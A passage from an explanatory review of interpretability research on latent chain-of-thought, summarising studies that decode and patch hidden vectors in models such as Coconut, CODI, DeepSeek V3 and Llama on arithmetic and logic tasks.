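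Each vector comes from the model's last layer, so the logit lens can convert it into tokens just as the model would. In one problem, CODI's vectors decoded to the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27 before the model answered 9. Among correctly answered problems, the decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1 per cent of the time for problems with one step, 83.9 per cent for two steps and 75.0 per cent for three. A result counted as decoded if it was among the five most probable tokens.

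The vectors may hold more than these numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results as its steps, it solved 34.0 per cent of the problems, well below CODI. But the two models also learned in different ways, which could account for some of the difference.

### Whether the vectors do the work

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at once. They tested it on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and made it switch to words after one or two vectors. In one puzzle, it gave "lempus" the highest probability (0.33) after one vector, but after two it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. They compared this process to breadth-first search, which keeps several branches open and discards the bad ones later.

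Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that the answers to such puzzles hardly depend on the vectors. Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answers when stopped before the first vector as they did with all six. Similarly, in ablations by Hao and colleagues, GPT-2 with the staged training but no vectors scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA, compared with 97.0 per cent for Coconut. The vectors contribute more on GSM8K, where GPT-2 scored 21.6 per cent without them and Coconut scored 34.1 per cent.

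Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore looked for solutions only on GSM8K-type problems. They took the ten most probable tokens at each vector and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution, allowing numbers from the question as inputs. For the Carmen problem, they found 30, 40 and 70 in that order. They found a correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems and 24 to 36 per cent of incorrectly answered ones, depending on the model. When they searched for solutions borrowed from unrelated problems, they found them only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, even counting the best of five.

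Dilgren and Wiegreffe also checked decoded steps without a reference solution. If a decoded 30 stands for Carmen's crossword time, changing 3 crosswords to 6 in the question should change it to 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67 per cent. This is good evidence about what the decoded number means, but it doesn't show that the model uses the number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

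In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a single hidden vector with zeros changed roughly 10 to 20 per cent of GSM8K answers in several models, and more in some. They also measured how changing one vector affected the answer the model would give after each later vector. With written steps, the strongest effect was usually on the next step, but with hidden vectors it was often on a later one. This is compatible with ordinary reasoning, because a result may not be needed until a later step, just as Carmen's 30 is needed for the 70 but not for the 40.

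### Chains in which every step needs the one before

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, removed this ambiguity by training small CODI models on a task with a fixed order:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, s₂ is 22 and s₃ is 39, the remainder of 89. The model receives the inputs and has to output the last s value.

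On two-step chains like this one, the logit lens gave s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors, and linear probes recovered s₂ almost perfectly. The vectors did not contain the last input, which the model took directly from the question and combined with s₂ when it answered.

To test whether the model used s₂, Liang and Pan paired chains that had the same last input but different values of s₂, and copied a hidden state from one run into the other. Copying the state at the first vector changed the answer to the other chain's answer in 80.1 per cent of cases, but copying it at the fifth did so in 0.5 per cent, although the probes still recovered s₂ there.

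The fifth vector is better described as a spare copy than as unused. Changing it leaves four earlier copies intact, whereas changing the first vector also changes the five that the model computes from it. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one vector, the model kept 97 per cent of its correct answers with the second vector and 47 per cent with the fifth.

Most three-step models formed both intermediate values. With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate value was decodable, or sometimes the last two, even at 31 steps. Adding layers or giving the model up to 20 vectors made little difference.

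### When an early value drops out of the answer

Multiplying out the chain shows how much the answer depends on an early value:

answer = sₜ × (product of all later inputs) + terms without sₜ (mod 50).

If that product is a multiple of 50, sₜ has no influence. This happens, for example, when the two remaining inputs are 10 and 15, whose product is 150. The table shows what three early values become by the end of the chain with a modulus of 50 and of 41.

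| Early value | Mod 50: next value | Mod 50: answer | Mod 41: next value | Mod 41: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| 8 | 31 | 16 | 40 | 27 |
| 9 | 41 | 16 | 9 | 13 |

With a modulus of 50, a model can answer 16 without working out the early value. If a decoder doesn't find that value, the model may have skipped the step. With a modulus of 41, which is prime, the product of the later inputs is never a multiple of 41, so different early values always lead to different answers.

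Skipping can't fully explain the missing values, however. In a 31-step chain with random inputs, the formula implies that the first value drops out about 99 per cent of the time, but in a four-step chain, s₂ drops out completely only about 11 per cent of the time, and it was already hard to decode. Often only part of s₂ matters. If the only later input is 10, the answer depends on the remainder of s₂ after division by 5, and a model could compute that remainder instead of the full value. A probe for the full value might then fail even though the model had computed what it needed for the answer.

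A value can also be missing because the model failed. On chains of up to 32 inputs, CODI's accuracy was below 9 per cent for the prime moduli 41, 43 and 47, and even the last intermediate value disappeared from its vectors. Accuracy reached 91.1 per cent with 48, but only 16.7 per cent with 46 and 20.0 per cent with 49. All three are composite, so the divide Liang and Pan describe between prime and composite moduli doesn't fully fit these results. The formula may explain the low scores. With 46, which is 2 × 23, an early value drops out completely only if one of the later inputs is exactly 23, which is rare.

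Liang and Pan repeated the experiment with lookup tables in place of arithmetic. Some tables send several values to the same result, while others keep all values distinct. Longer chains showed the same contrast. But in five-step chains, all the intermediate values remained decodable when every table merged values, even though skipping should have been easiest there. They conclude that the outcome depends on how hard the task is for the model and how much early information it can discard.

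### Computing over meaningless dots

Large language models can also compute without words without being trained to do so. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed filler such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5" between a question and the answer. Filler adds no information, but each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4 to 36.4 per cent for Kimi K2. Gains on other tasks were smaller. On sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent.

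Their decoder needs no training and no labels:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all the questions, which removes tokens that are always likely.
3. Add up what remains for each token and keep the 50 highest.
4. Give this list to another language model, without the question, and ask what the first model was reasoning about.

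The table shows how often this recovered the intermediate values in correctly answered questions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeds if the values are among its first two guesses.

| Task and model | In the top two tokens (%) | With the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
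| Letter of an unstated name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of an unstated name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

Some of the judge's success comes from its own knowledge. If "tungsten" is on the list, the judge can supply the atomic number, 74, without reading it there. When Brauer and colleagues replaced both true numbers on the lists with random ones, the judge still named the true pair in 39.2 per cent of cases for DeepSeek and 28.2 per cent for Kimi. The equations are the cleanest test because they use invented variable names and random numbers, so the judge has nothing to guess from.

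The decoder also helped locate errors. When DeepSeek got a sum of two facts wrong, both numbers were usually still present in the filler but their sum was not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the filler by pairing questions that added the same number to different facts. They took the stored vectors that later positions read through attention and copied only those at the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. For sums of two facts, copying the vectors at just the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to decode produced 93 per cent of the full effect on the ranking. The Jacobian lens identified the same layers and positions.

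The dots work differently from written steps. In the equations, the intermediate values were spread across the filler positions and appeared in order of layer, without the inversion found in some longer factual questions. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on heatmaps from a single task. They also chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and didn't test a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

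### Moving a written solution's hidden states

Hidden states might also contain information that a written solution leaves out. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. For each problem, they had a model write out a solution and saved its hidden states at every token, in about half of the layers. They then gave the model the same problem and asked for only the final number. Before it replied, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with a saved state from the same layer, and they repeated this for every saved state.

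Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with written steps and 8.7 per cent without. At least one replacement led to the right answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems for Llama and 99.7 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's written solution was wrong for 211 problems, and at least one replacement recovered the right answer for all but six of them. Replacements succeeded much less often on those problems, in 12.6 per cent of attempts on average.

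In one problem, Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. Llama's written solution accounted for only one cat and gave 6 days. After Mehrafarin and colleagues inserted a state from near the beginning of that solution, the model wrote a new one that included all three cats and gave the correct answer, 2 days.

They conclude that the hidden states contained enough information to solve the problem even when the written solution failed. But an inserted state may only have prompted the model to work through the problem again. Replies with full written steps were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for bare answers. In Qwen, replacements succeeded most often in the last layer, where they can directly change only the first token of the reply, so they may have worked just by producing an opening word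 that leads into a worked solution.

As with back-patching, the number of attempts makes the 99.5 per cent less impressive. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama had about 65,000 successful replacements, or 650 per problem. When Mehrafarin and colleagues substituted random vectors of the same length in those cases, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. Most of the successes disappeared, so the saved states clearly matter. But the 99.5 per cent should be compared with the share of problems for which at least one random vector leads to the right answer, which could also be high with so many attempts per problem.

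Very short replies are better evidence that a state already held the answer, because they leave the model little room to work out a new solution. When replies were limited to fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the written solution yielded the most answers, but only after a search through at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

A wrong written solution records only one attempt, so it is weak evidence that a model can't solve the problem. Llama could count Imma's cats correctly when it started again, but that doesn't mean it already had the answer 2 while it was writing 6.
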